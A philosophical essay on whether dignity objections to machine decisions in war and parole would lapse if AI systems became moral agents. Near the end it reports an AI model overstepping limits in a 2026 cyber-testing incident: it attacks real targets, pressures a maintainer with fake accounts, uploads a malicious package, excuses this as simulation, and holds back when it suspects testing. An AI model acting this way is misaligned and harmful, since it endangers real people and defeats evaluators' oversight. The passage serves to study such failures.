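# Would dignity objections to machine decisions lapse if AI systems became moral agents?

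## What the dignity objection claims and what would make it lapse

The dignity objection is a moral argument against letting machines decide grave matters about people, such as whether someone dies, goes to prison or receives medical treatment. Its proponents think that even a correct decision by a machine wrongs the person, because it fails to respect their dignity, meaning a worth that others must respect and may not trade against other goods. The objection became prominent in the 2010s in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Early proponents also applied it to courts and hospitals.

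Whether the objection would hold against every possible AI system depends on its basis. Its proponents often point to something machines lack, such as an understanding of what a life is worth, which a future AI system might have. At other times they hold that such decisions belong to humans, and no AI system will ever be human. Much of the literature does not distinguish between these two claims.

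### The objection as its proponents put it

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, gave the objection its best-known form in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which he submitted as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. He wrote that even if autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war and would save lives on average, one would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, he argued, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

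Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, later split the debate into two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?". To answer the first, he imagined a kind of Turing test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to work out whether a human or a machine chose the targets. If the experts cannot tell, the machine targets properly. Some writers stop there, but Heyns thought the second question remained open, even for enemy soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill, so the dignity objection does not depend on the machine making a mistake.

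He gave several reasons, and they don't all support the same conclusion. He argued that the person under attack becomes an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality" and don't understand what it means to take a life. He conceded that some humans lack that understanding too, but said machines "by their very nature can never have it". He drew on Thomas Nagel's view that force in war must remain a relationship between persons. He also objected that whoever programs such a weapon decides to kill in advance and in the abstract, much as a legislature does when it makes the death penalty mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria. But humans write those statutes, and the statutes are wrong because nobody weighs the particular case. A machine that did weigh it would avoid this objection.

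The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro reached the same conclusion through a legal argument. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argued that the laws of war already presuppose human deliberation, since their rules need interpretation and someone has to weigh lives against military aims. He concluded that we have a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force. He treated whether a machine could perform acceptably as an empirical question, separate from the moral question of whether it should make such decisions at all. In matters of justice, he held in advance that no level of performance would justify replacing a human with a machine, and that a machine that judged better than people should advise them instead.

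Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn made the objection in Kantian terms in 2013, writing that to program a robot to kill a human is "to treat a rational being as if it were ...". In *Acting vs. being moral* (2014), they argued that better behaviour would not answer the objection, because a robot can copy what a moral person does but cannot be moral. In their view, the process of arriving at an answer to a moral question matters more than the answer, and no behavioural test can fully judge that process.

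The objection also applies outside war. Heyns held that even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's, people would still think that computers cannot dispense justice, which he called "ultimately a strictly human affair". He also had euthanasia and the distribution of public resources in mind. Asaro suggested that similar arguments might apply to automated arrest, detention, deportation, eviction and denial of healthcare. Parole decisions belong on the same list.

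Many people without a theory of dignity share the reaction. In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies that found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. The aversion stemmed partly from a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, so for these participants at least, the problem seems to be something machines lack. This is evidence about where the intuition comes from, but it doesn't settle whether the intuition is right.

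### Dignity in Kant

Kant's main discussion of dignity is in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He divides what has value into what has a price and what has a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a broken tool can be replaced by a new one, but something with a dignity has no equivalent. Excusing disrespect towards one person by pointing to benefits elsewhere treats that person as having a price, which is why accuracy figures don't persuade proponents of the objection.

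The *Groundwork* turns this into a rule, the formula of humanity: treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger who uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home does the driver no wrong, because the driver has agreed to the arrangement and has their own purposes in it. A slaveholder breaks the rule by treating a person only as a tool. Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends for oneself by reason, not the human species.

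Kant then pictures all beings with this capacity as members of a single community, the kingdom of ends, in which each member is both an author of the moral law and subject to it. Members have dignity because they have autonomy, which for Kant is the capacity to govern oneself by principles that hold for everyone. Ariadna Pop (2018), a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns against confusing this with autonomy in the military sense. A weapon is autonomous in that sense if it picks its targets unaided, which has nothing to do with moral law.

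In the sentence Pop quotes, Kant calls autonomy the ground of the dignity "of the human and of every rational nature", so humans have dignity because they are rational. Aeon's *Raising Good Robots* cites a related remark from the *Groundwork*, that the rule against lying binds all rational beings, not only humans. On this account, an AI system that could govern its conduct by moral principles would belong to the kingdom of ends and have the duties and dignity of a member. According to MacIntosh (2016), robots can take part in some elements of law and morality in Kant only once they can set ends and invest in them emotionally.

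So a writer who rests the dignity objection on Kant will struggle to apply it to every possible machine. Kant gives grounds for objecting to a decider that lacks reason, but it is much harder to find grounds in his work for objecting to a rational decider simply because it is not human.

The formula of humanity also doesn't settle who must make which decision, because it governs how agents treat people. A machine that is not an agent cannot treat anyone as a mere means, any more than a rockfall can. If its decisions wrong people, the humans who put it in charge must have committed the wrong, whereas a machine that became an agent could commit the wrong itself.

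### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent, in the standard sense, is a being that can act morally and that others expect to do so (Brey 2014). Such a being can act for moral reasons, owes duties to others and does wrong when it breaks them. Engineers call systems "autonomous" even when they fall far short of this. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) describes a range of autonomous systems, from a weapon that can carry out some significant operation without direct human oversight to a moral agent with free will and responsibility for its own actions. Only a machine at the top of that range would be an AI moral agent.

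A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while most adults are both. For Kant the two go together, since the capacity that binds a being to the moral law also gives it dignity. Other philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity to feel. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, describes a dispute in which some hold that robots could never have sentience and so could never have moral status of their own, while others expect them to have both. If moral status depends on sentience, an AI system that feels nothing might act for moral reasons and owe duties without being a moral patient.

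The dignity objection is chiefly about agency, since it concerns what a decider does to a decision subject, the person the decision is about. Whether the decider is also a moral patient matters for the separate question of what people would owe an AI system that they put to work judging them.

### Two arguments under one name

The statements above contain two arguments that are easy to confuse. One of them can be called the missing-feature argument:

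1. A decision on a grave matter respects the decision subject's dignity only if the decider has feature X.
2. Machines lack X.
3. Therefore a machine's decision on a grave matter fails to respect the decision subject's dignity, even when it is correct.

X might be moral understanding (a grasp of why an act is right or wrong), the ability to answer for what one has done, or something else. The other is the humans-only argument:

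1. A decision on a grave matter respects the decision subject's dignity only if decider and decision subject stand in relationship R.
2. R can hold only between human beings.
3. No machine is a human being.
4. Therefore a machine's decision on a grave matter fails to respect the decision subject's dignity, even when it is correct.

The missing-feature argument depends on what machines become. Its second premise is that machines lack X, so if engineers one day build a machine that has X, the premise is false of that machine and the conclusion no longer follows. Heyns tried to rule this out with the word "never". That makes the premise stronger, but it is still a claim about what machines can be like, and a machine with moral understanding would refute it. The argument may also imply more than its users want. If respect requires X, then a human judge who lacks X disrespects defendants, and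 Heyns had already granted that some humans lack the qualities he had in mind.

Advances in engineering cannot undermine the humans-only argument, because its premises concern a relationship and membership of a species, and an AI system could acquire every human mental capacity without making either premise false. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) consider it an advantage of this kind of principle that a technological fix is less likely to defeat it. This also matters tactically, and The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) observed that opponents of autonomous weapons were relying increasingly on objections that do not depend on technological capability.

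That security comes with a heavier burden of proof. Defenders of the humans-only argument have to say what R is and why it matters, and many natural descriptions of R are lists of features. If R is the relationship between beings who can each hold the other to account, for example, then any being with the right capacities can enter it. The second premise is then false, and the argument becomes a missing-feature argument.

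Proponents rarely say whether their objection is that machines lack some feature or simply that they aren't human. Asaro writes that commanders cannot delegate authority to autonomous weapons because these "are not responsible human agents". That wording leaves open whether the problem is that they aren't responsible, which might change, or that they aren't human, which would not. Elsewhere he writes that the law needs a human as legal agent, "independent of the moral requirement that they be moral agents", which is a humans-only claim, at least about law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, objects that because they are not living beings, they lack a "uniquely human capacity" to understand and respect the value of a life. This objection appeals to a feature, but calling it uniquely human assumes that no machine could have it, which is the point in dispute.

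Both arguments also assume that respect depends on something about the decider beyond its conduct. Kahn (2022) rejects this assumption in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. He holds that the use of an autonomous weapon meets the basic standard of respect if and only if the weapon acts in a way functionally equivalent to how a responsible combatant would act. If he is right, the first premise of each argument is false, and a machine that met this standard would do no special wrong to the people it targets, whether or not it was a moral agent.

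### The substitution test

A thought experiment helps to tell the arguments apart. A prisoner, Marsh, has served eight years of a twelve-year sentence for armed robbery and applies for parole. In one version, a board of three people reads the file, interviews Marsh and refuses parole. In the other, an AI system does the same. The refusal is correct in both versions because Marsh does not meet the conditions for release. The board and the system are also equally accurate over all the cases they hear, so Marsh cannot complain that the machine was more likely to decide wrongly. Any complaint that Marsh could still make against the machine but not against the board is a candidate for the dignity objection.

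We apply the substitution test to that leftover complaint. We keep the decision and its accuracy fixed, imagine that the AI system has one feature it lacks, and ask whether the complaint remains. If Marsh objects that the system had no idea what four more years in a cell would mean, we imagine that it understood this as well as any member of the board.

The objection might then lapse. Marsh may still hate the decision, but would have no complaint against the system that didn't apply equally to the board. That would mean the objection was based on the system's lack of understanding, and only ever applied to machines that lack it.

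The objection may instead survive. Marsh grants that the system understood and still finds it degrading that a machine made the decision. This supports the humans-only argument less than it appears to, because the test may have added the wrong feature. Marsh may have resented that nobody would have to answer for the refusal. The objection has to survive the addition of each plausible feature before its survival begins to suggest that it rests on a relationship machines cannot enter.

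A different objection may also replace the old one. An AI system that understands punishment well enough to judge Marsh may have formed its own view of what robbers deserve, and Marsh can fairly ask who gave it the authority to act on that view. This question did not arise with a scoring program. The new objection is distinct from the old one because it needs a different remedy. It concerns the system's authority, so giving the system more understanding would not resolve it.

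We can also run the test in reverse by removing the feature from the humans. Suppose the board members are indifferent to prisoners, work through a checklist and reach the same correct refusal. If Marsh has the same complaint against them as against the machine, a human decider is not enough to secure respect. If Marsh has no complaint against them, the objection probably did not rest on the feature.

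The test depends on adding features separately, which may not always be possible. For instance, a system may be unable to understand what a prison cell is like unless it has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Adding one feature would then add others, and if the objection lapsed, we would not know which feature had mattered.

### Whether dignity is too vague to bear the weight

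Several philosophers think an argument this important should not rest on the word "dignity". Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls human dignity an "essentially open concept". He thinks this openness explains its success in international politics, where it lets fierce opponents take a common position, but the same openness may make it unsuitable for an argument. As Sharkey (2019) reports in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Birnbacher objects to applying dignity to the human species rather than to individuals, to stretching it until it covers the whole of morality, and to using it merely to voice an emotional reaction.

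Birnbacher prefers to tie dignity to a short list of basic rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. On this view, autonomous weapons threaten civilians' dignity, largely through the dread they cause. But remote-controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread, and Birnbacher does not accept that a decision is demeaning just because a machine makes it.

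Sharkey, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, similarly advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She accepts that these weapons are against human dignity, but finds that people mean too many things by the phrase and that other weapons violate it too. Pop would drop the concept from the debate until those who use it agree on a meaning.

Separating the grounds of the objection answers part of this complaint. Sharkey herself reports a 2018 study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation that begins to do so. It distinguishes the attacker's duty to ground any killing in human judgement from the victim's right to be able to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Both claims are definite, and a critic can dispute either without first settling what dignity is. The same is true of the numbered arguments above. Once a proponent has named X or R, most of the vagueness is gone, and so is the room for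 rhetoric that Birnbacher and Pop complain about.

The complaint that other weapons also offend dignity is much weaker in a case like Marsh's. Any indignity in four more years of prison is the same whether the board or the AI system imposes them, so it cannot explain a difference between the two. It is harder to answer the charge that naming X does not show that respect requires it. Someone who says that a decider must understand the worth of the person it judges still has to explain what that person loses when a decider without such understanding reaches the same correct result.

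## Understanding a person's worth and acting on it

Marsh may have lost, among other things, a refusal made for good reasons. A conscientious parole board refuses because Marsh still endangers people who matter, and it does so with some reluctance because Marsh matters too and four years is a long time. An AI system that grasps none of this reaches the same decision partly on the basis of Marsh's record, without taking Marsh's worth into account.

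In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. They wrote mainly about war, but their reasoning also applies to prisons and hospitals.

### The right-reasons argument

The paper contains two arguments. One concerns moral judgement in general:

1. No list of rules, however long, captures moral judgement.
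2. A machine can only follow rules.
3. Therefore a machine cannot replicate moral judgement.

Philosophers from very different schools accept something like the first premise. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy think a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another, so no principle holds everywhere. Mill believed in a general principle but still thought every rule of conduct would need exceptions. Even to follow a rule against attacking anyone who is surrendering, soldiers need someone to recognise that a man waving a shirt is surrendering. Purves and colleagues thought this takes abilities no machine could have, such as moral imagination, or perhaps experiences with a particular felt quality.

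The second premise looks weaker now. They had in mind what they called "weak AI", meaning systems that are expert in one narrow domain and could not hold a conversation. A language model learns from examples instead of following written rules for its answers, and people learn to apply words like "cruel" in roughly the same way. If a trained network counts as a very long rule because it is still a program, then a brain that obeys the laws of physics might count as one too. The argument also has little bearing on correct decisions. If poor judgement led a machine to choose badly, its accuracy would suffer, and Marsh's two possible deciders are equally accurate.

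The other argument grants the machine perfect results:

1. A decision to kill someone is morally defective in one respect unless the decider makes it for the right reasons, even if the killing is justified.
2. To act for a reason, a decider must have beliefs and desires that lead to the act, or must take something to count in favour of it.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. Therefore a machine's decision to kill is morally defective in one respect, however accurate the machine is.

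Two imaginary soldiers support the first premise. One is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but never sees the harm an act would do as a reason against it. Because he follows orders and the laws of war, he kills only people he may lawfully kill. The other is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he enlists and eagerly kills enemy soldiers, always following the rules. Most people would be uneasy about having either man in the army. Purves and colleagues think this unease is justified and shows that acting well in war requires more than attacking the right targets.

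Purves and colleagues anticipate two replies. The first is that a soldier acts for the state, so private motives may not matter. They answer that we care why a police officer makes an arrest, even when the arrest is part of the job. The second is that some sociopaths get into every army. They answer that expecting a few to slip through is very different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to war, and that deploying autonomous weapons would be more like the policy.

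The racist is a poor model for a machine, however, because he kills people for hateful reasons, and a machine without understanding hates nobody. It is more like the sociopath, and the case against him is weaker. Much of the worry about a sociopath is that he might act badly when the rules run out or nobody is watching. That worry goes away if we stipulate that he will always choose as well as a decent soldier would. It may still seem wrong for him to kill people whose deaths mean nothing to him, but much less wrong than killing out of hatred, as the racist does.

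Purves and colleagues present their objection as a pro tanto reason against using autonomous weapons, meaning one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. They call it non-contingent because better engineering would not remove it, though it might remove an objection about mistakes. For example, an autonomous landmine would choose whom to kill without acting for the right reasons, which counts against using it rather than an ordinary landmine, which makes no choice. But if the autonomous landmine could tell soldiers from civilians, it would spare people whom ordinary landmines kill. Similarly, they say that autonomous weapons in general might be permissible overall if they made far fewer moral mistakes than human soldiers.

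The label "non-contingent" depends entirely on the third premise. T. M. Scanlon holds that taking something as a reason means having a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of an act. Mark Schroeder holds that the consideration must strike the agent as salient in a certain way. Purves and colleagues say that AI is capable of neither. They mention the idea that engineers might one day replicate a human mind, but set it aside because only a small minority hold it. If a future parole system could treat Marsh's interest in freedom as a reason for release, the third premise would be false of that system and the objection would lapse. The case of the sociopathic soldier applies the substitution test in reverse and shows that the objection also covers some humans, which its proponents accept.

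### Moral agency without consciousness

Whether a machine could take anything as a reason depends on what that involves. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides moral agency into four capacities and argues that none requires phenomenal consciousness. She asks us to imagine building a robot with everything a moral agent needs except experiences. Her standard is demanding, since the robot must be fit to bear responsibility for what it does.

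The first capacity is action. On the standard account, a being acts intentionally when its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. Semler points out that these states often come with no feeling. A traveller who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a longing for it. These states count as beliefs and desires because of how they combine to produce behaviour.

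Moral agents also need moral concepts. Toddlers act but are not moral agents, partly because they have no concept of wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways, so someone who has never touched sandpaper can still have the concept of sandpaper. Pain is a harder case. She grants that an unfeeling being would not know what pain is like, but argues that it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. She thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

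Her third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, requires an agent to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decision because of them. Semler's example is a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander and still fail to count the injury against taking that route. A parole board could likewise notice that Marsh has a dying parent and give this no weight. A responsive board would weigh it and would decide differently in at least some cases where the facts were different.

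Moral understanding takes more than weighing reasons correctly, which someone could do by following a manual. Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and can do the same in similar cases. A board member who understands why the state shouldn't hold prisoners longer than it has reason to can see what follows for a patient detained in a psychiatric ward. These are all abilities to reason, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires experience.

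Understanding a person's worth may also require empathy. Semler distinguishes representing how someone feels from feeling it with them, and argues that representing it can supply all the information a moral decision needs. Critics cite psychopaths, who tend to be good at representing others' feelings but bad at sharing them, as evidence that shared feeling is essential. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and that their other deficits, such as poor self-control, could explain their conduct.

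### Whether a being that feels nothing can value anything

Carissa Véliz, who supervised Semler's doctorate, holds the opposite view. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as humans do in moral matters but feel nothing. They give to charity, keep promises and apologise, without pleasure or guilt. Véliz thinks we can conceive of such creatures, but not as moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

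1. A moral agent must understand what its actions do to others.
2. Understanding what it is to inflict pain requires having felt pain.
3. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything, because nothing matters to it.
4. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
5. Therefore a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.

She describes a robot that offers to carry heavy groceries for someone who is struggling. She says the person's aching arms are only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help. The robot has no desire to relieve them and no idea what an aching arm feels like. At most, its "values" are items on a list with numbers attached. She adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the goals their makers set for them. That was a fair description of the scoring programs she had in mind, which picked job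 candidates or estimated the risk of crime. It fits a language model less clearly, because a language model can argue about its goals and sometimes changes its answer in response to reasons.

Semler focuses on the second premise. People often understand wrongs far outside their own experience. We know that hurting an octopus is wrong, and why, without having any idea what its pain is like. Having been sad doesn't teach someone what depression is like, and a depressed person may resent the suggestion that it does. Semler argues that if people can understand wrongs so far outside their experience, experience cannot be what produces that understanding.

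Véliz has a good answer to this. She requires only that we know what pain and pleasure are, not that we have felt every kind of pain. Someone who thinks about the octopus can draw on their own past pain, which a being that has never felt anything can't do. Semler concedes that all the people in her examples are conscious and that her conclusion is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

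The two are close to a stalemate on knowledge of pain. The third premise matters more to the dignity objection, since the complaint was that the machine doesn't care about Marsh. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still have a desire for others to do well, and could act on it. It is hard to say whether that counts as caring, but people who take their idea of dignity from Kant have weak grounds for denying it. In Kant's ethics, an act has moral worth when the agent does it from duty, with or without sympathy. Kant described respect for the moral law as a feeling, but one that reason itself produces. A Kantian who required a judge to have felt pain would be adding a condition that has little to do with what Kant thought made people worthy of respect.

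If Véliz is right, an AI system must be able to feel before the objection can lapse. This is a stricter requirement, perhaps much stricter, because she suspects that only beings with biological bodies can be sentient. But her argument would not apply to a machine that could suffer, even though the machine would not be human. Semler believes that a moral agent without feelings would be unsuited to some decisions even if its agency were not in doubt.

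### Decisions that are not actions

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, offers a different account of what a person loses when a machine decides correctly. In the paper's example, Camilla, an executive, has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but she doesn't have time to find it, and company policy lets her delegate. She could flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system. The coin is unreliable. The assistant manager and the AI system are equally reliable, and both would choose as Camilla would have chosen and give good justifications.

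Semler thinks that Camilla still does something wrong if she uses the system. The assistant's choice is an action that comes from beliefs, desires and intentions, while the system's output is mere behaviour, so Camilla has replaced a moral action with an event. Fabiana, who loses her job, is harmed, but the system hasn't wronged her, because only a moral agent can wrong anyone. A man can demand an apology and compensation from a passer-by who pushes him over, but not from a wind that blows him over. Likewise, Fabiana can't demand them from the system for its decision.

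One objection is that it may seem better to suffer only a harm than both a harm and a wrong. Semler answers that Fabiana has a right to a fair decision, and that a decider that cannot violate this right cannot respect it either. Similarly, she says, if nobody ever made a promise, nobody would ever break one, but people would lose something valuable. Another objection is that Camilla has wronged Fabiana, so Fabiana still has someone to complain about. Semler responds that Fabiana could then complain that Camilla used a machine, but not that the decision to dismiss her was itself a wrong.

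She also describes how delegating moral decisions could harm the people who delegate them. In a scenario she calls moral shrinking, people hand over all their moral decisions to accurate AI systems, until they have little left to do but maintain the machinery. Their moral skills decline, and they deal with one another less. This may be a good reason to keep making our own decisions, but it is not a dignity objection, because it is not a complaint on Fabiana's behalf.

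The argument from Fabiana's rights is open to doubt. Semler allows that Camilla might flip a coin if the two employees were equally deserving. A coin can't respect anyone, but Camilla could show respect for both employees by choosing a fair way to decide. It is not clear why she couldn't do the same by choosing a system that she knows to be fair and accurate. Respect may be required, but people might show it when they design the procedure and choose to use it. On that view, Marsh would have no complaint about a machine's correct refusal as long as the people who set up the system had taken proper care.

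Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't apply to an AI system that is a moral agent. Such a system's choice would be an action, and Fabiana could say that the system had wronged her. Camilla would then be in the same position as if she had asked her assistant. However, Semler thinks that some beings could do wrong without being fit to bear responsibility for it, and that a weaker version of her objection would apply to them. The objection would therefore lapse completely only if the system were a full moral agent, one that is responsible for what it does.

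### Whether correct conduct is enough

Kahn's standard of basic respect depends only on conduct. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, he sets four conditions for an attack in a just war to show basic respect: it must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, not target non-combatants, and minimise any incidental harm to them. A weapon could meet all four conditions regardless of what it understands.

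Kahn starts from personal autonomy, the capacity to govern one's life by one's own values, which he takes to be part of the basis of dignity. Non-combatants have chosen not to fight, and attacking them as if they were soldiers treats them as if they could not make that choice. This wrong depends on whom the weapon attacks, not on the attacker's state of mind.

Kahn then describes an officer who has to capture a position. The only available soldiers would probably kill civilians, but an advanced autonomous weapon would not. Kahn concludes that the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would also prevent atrocities. In another case, good soldiers are available but the weapon is even better at sparing civilians. He thinks the officer must still use it unless there is some other reason not to. These cases show that dignity can be a reason to use a machine, which is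 awkward for anyone who wants an absolute ban. But in each case the machine is better than the soldiers at sparing civilians. When the two are equally good at this, Kahn's standard gives no reason to prefer either.

The standard does less to protect enemy soldiers, because three of its four conditions protect non-combatants and the fourth requires only that the attack be necessary. Heyns objected partly on behalf of soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill. Kahn accepts that sending a machine against them might express contempt, but he treats this as a lesser offence against dignity and gives priority to protecting civilians.

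Kahn also has to account for the racist soldier, who satisfies all four conditions. He could say that hatred makes the soldier a bad person without making his killings wrong. Many people will find this hard to accept, especially in a case Purves and colleagues imagine, where a state deliberately recruits racists and so makes the hatred part of official policy.

A patient who learns that a surgeon operated well purely for the money may think less of the surgeon but probably doesn't feel wronged, whereas the same patient might well feel wronged on learning that the surgeon despised people like them. If that reaction is sound, bad reasons can wrong someone even when the conduct is correct, but indifference, the mere absence of good reasons, often does not. The right-reasons objection to today's machines is then weaker than the soldier cases first suggest. Parole may be an exception, because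 the board owes Marsh its reasons as well as a result. But an accurate statement of what justifies the refusal may be enough, and a machine might be able to supply that.

### Whether trained values can be a system's own

Suppose, though, that reasons do matter and an AI system speaks thoughtfully about what Marsh would lose over four more years. A sceptic can say that the system's makers trained it to talk this way, so the concern is theirs and not the system's.

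Semler makes this objection to ChatGPT. After training it on text, its developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that would rank highly. Semler concludes that when the chatbot refuses to write something sexist, it is tracking what people prefer rather than what is right, since it would have produced sexist answers if the raters had liked them. She compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that some systems trained by reinforcement learning act for reasons in a minimal sense, because they plan ahead for the greatest reward. Semler replies that even if this is true of ChatGPT, its reasons are not moral ones.

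This argument moves too quickly from how a system acquired its dispositions to what they respond to. Evolution favoured parents whose behaviour spread their genes, but parents look after their children because they love them. Similarly, training that rewards answers people like could produce a system that responds only to approval, or one that responds to cruelty and unfairness themselves. We can't tell which we have just from knowing how the system was trained. Nor does it help the argument that different raters would have produced different values, since children raised in different families would also have different values.

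Semler recognises the comparison with children, but in her view children grow up to think critically about what they learned, and she doubts that training of this kind could give a system the same ability. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, calls this ability reflective distance. Someone who makes moral judgements can step back from any goal, including one they strongly want to achieve, and ask whether it would be good to pursue it. Neither a system that simply maximises a fixed reward nor one that has learned to predict people's moral judgements can do this, and the second would also preserve the mistakes of the people it learned from.

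The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what humans want and learn it by watching them. Sparks thinks this is more promising but still not enough, because whole societies have wanted terrible things, such as keeping people in subservient roles because of their race or sex. A machine that knew exactly what everyone wanted would still have to be able to question whether those wants were right. Sparks doesn't think such a machine is impossible, though nobody yet knows how to express this kind of questioning in terms that engineers can use.

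So a system's values should be judged by whether it can examine them, keep them when someone offers a bad argument, and revise them when someone offers a good one. It doesn't count against them that they came from training. Some early evidence on how systems respond to bad arguments comes from a 2023 experiment that Semler cites, in which language models that had answered difficult questions correctly often gave up their answers when users raised invalid objections. Any confident lawyer could sway a parole system that behaved like this, and it would be odd to call its view of Marsh its own. But many people also hold moral views that they have never examined, and some parole board members must be among them.

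### What AI systems show so far

In her thesis, completed in January 2025, Semler concluded that the AI systems of the time were not agents and had only minimal moral competence. Her evidence came mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, and some of it looked favourable to them. Researchers at Microsoft gave several models the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to resolve moral dilemmas and rate the considerations that bear on them. GPT-4 scored at about the level of a graduate student. In another study, people judged ChatGPT's responses to moral scenarios to be better than human-written ones.

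Semler gave two reasons to doubt that these results showed moral understanding. One was that the models reasoned badly in general. They failed at multiplying long numbers and at multi-step inferences, and she doubted that OpenAI's o1, then a new model trained to reason, had solved the problem. This reason is now out of date. The leading models of late 2026 handle chains of reasoning far longer than any in the studies she cites, so if they lack moral understanding, it is not because they can't reason.

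Her other reason still applies. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing has seen many moral arguments, so it is likely to produce good ones when asked. This doesn't show that its stated reasons influence what it does. Finding that out requires watching it act, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an unplanned chance to do so in July 2026.

The institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The worst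 case, as AISI (2026) describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others rely on. The model submitted such code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

Its researchers then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. While working on the task, it frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were only part of the simulation. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. These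 problems were clearest in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Anthropic had described the same pattern in a September 2026 review of cybersecurity incidents. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Its reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic classed part of the problem as recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

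On Semler's account, the model's answers to direct questions suggest that it could recognise a morally important fact. It failed at the last part of responsiveness to reasons, the ability to change course because of them. She had anticipated this kind of failure, suggesting that a system might be unable to overcome its training goals, just as a person with a severe addiction may be unable to resist an urge. A harsher comparison is with the sociopathic soldier. Some psychologists think that psychopaths can tell right from wrong perfectly well but are not moved by it.

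The findings show that a model's answers to moral questions are poor evidence of what will guide its actions. The model could still be a moral agent, since people also do things they know to be wrong and convince themselves that nobody will really get hurt. A model under pressure to complete a technical task, such as a hacking test, may also behave differently when its task is to judge a person, as in a parole hearing.

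Better behaviour can be hard to interpret too. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. A model that holds back because it thinks someone is watching resembles Semler's man with the sexist joke. To find out whether an AI system would refuse Marsh parole for the right reasons, testers would have to do more than read its written decision. They would have to give it another incentive, such as a target for clearing cases, and see whether the facts about Marsh still determined the outcome when it had no sign that anyone was checking.

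## Recognition between the decider and the person decided about

Even if an AI system refused Marsh parole for the right reasons, with nobody checking, Marsh might still have a complaint. A parole board is made up of people, who can see a prisoner as someone with a life of their own and respond as one person to another. Marsh might want that recognition as well as a well-reasoned decision.

The argument from recognition looks like a version of the humans-only argument, since it concerns a relationship between the decider and the person decided about. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this kind of relationship central to his case against autonomous weapons, drawing on an essay by Thomas Nagel about the ethics of war. Whether the argument rules out every possible AI system depends on who can take part in the relationship.

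### Nagel's principle

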